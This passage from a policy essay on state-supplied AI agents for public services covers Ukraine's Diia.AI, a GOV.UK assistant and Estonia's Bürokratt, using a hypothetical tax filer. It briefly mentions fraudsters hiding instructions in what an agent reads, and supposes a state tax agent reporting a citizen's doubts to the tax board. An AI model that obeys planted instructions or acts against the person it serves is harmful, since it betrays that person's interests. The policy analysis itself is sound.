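Governments could avoid some of these problems by supplying the agent themselves. In September 2025 Ukraine opened Diia.AI, an assistant on its state portal, and the first service it could complete was issuing an income certificate. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for GOV.UK, its main website, beginning with a pilot for jobseekers. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), Estonia is upgrading it with a language model that can request information from the state's data infrastructure, and hopes it will eventually coordinate different agencies' agents.

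Defense One (2025) reported in October on a white paper from the Agentic State group, to which Prime Minister Michal's government had contributed. It describes how leaders could use AI to go beyond answering citizens' questions, by drafting and carrying out policies and laws and offering more services at lower cost.

A state agent is easier to control than one from the open market. The state knows which version is running, can test updates before release, and can limit the agent to a short list of actions. An assistant that issues income certificates, for example, reads mostly official records, so a fraudster has fewer places to hide instructions. A state agent also doesn't need to borrow a person's login, because it works inside the state's own systems, and the state can identify it correctly in its logs.

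A state agent could work rather well for Marta. Her company keeps its books in e-Financials, which the state runs, so the agent could prepare the return without sending her accounts to another company. A business that uses private accounting software would benefit much less, as would an e-resident who also has to file taxes in another country.

Relying on a single agent supplied by the state has drawbacks. If a private bookkeeping agent has a fault, its customers file wrong returns, and the tax board may notice that they differ from everyone else's. The same fault in the state's agent could make most returns in the country wrong in the same way, so none would stand out. The tax board also has a conflict of interest. Its agent has no commercial reason to look for every deduction Marta's company may claim, and it might tell the board about doubts she would have preferred to discuss with an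 accountant first.

Liability would be simpler in one respect, because the state could hardly blame Marta for a figure its own software had entered. But the agent would probably ask her to confirm the return, and the state might then argue that she had approved the mistake. A law that introduces a state agent should settle this in advance, for example by waiving interest and penalties on errors the agent makes using data the state already held.

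Estonia could have both a state agent and private ones. The state's agent could use the same interface as Marta's and work under the same kind of mandate, with the same limits on amounts and refunds. Marta could then switch agents after a bad month, and the tax board could compare how many corrections each agent's returns needed, including those of its own agent.
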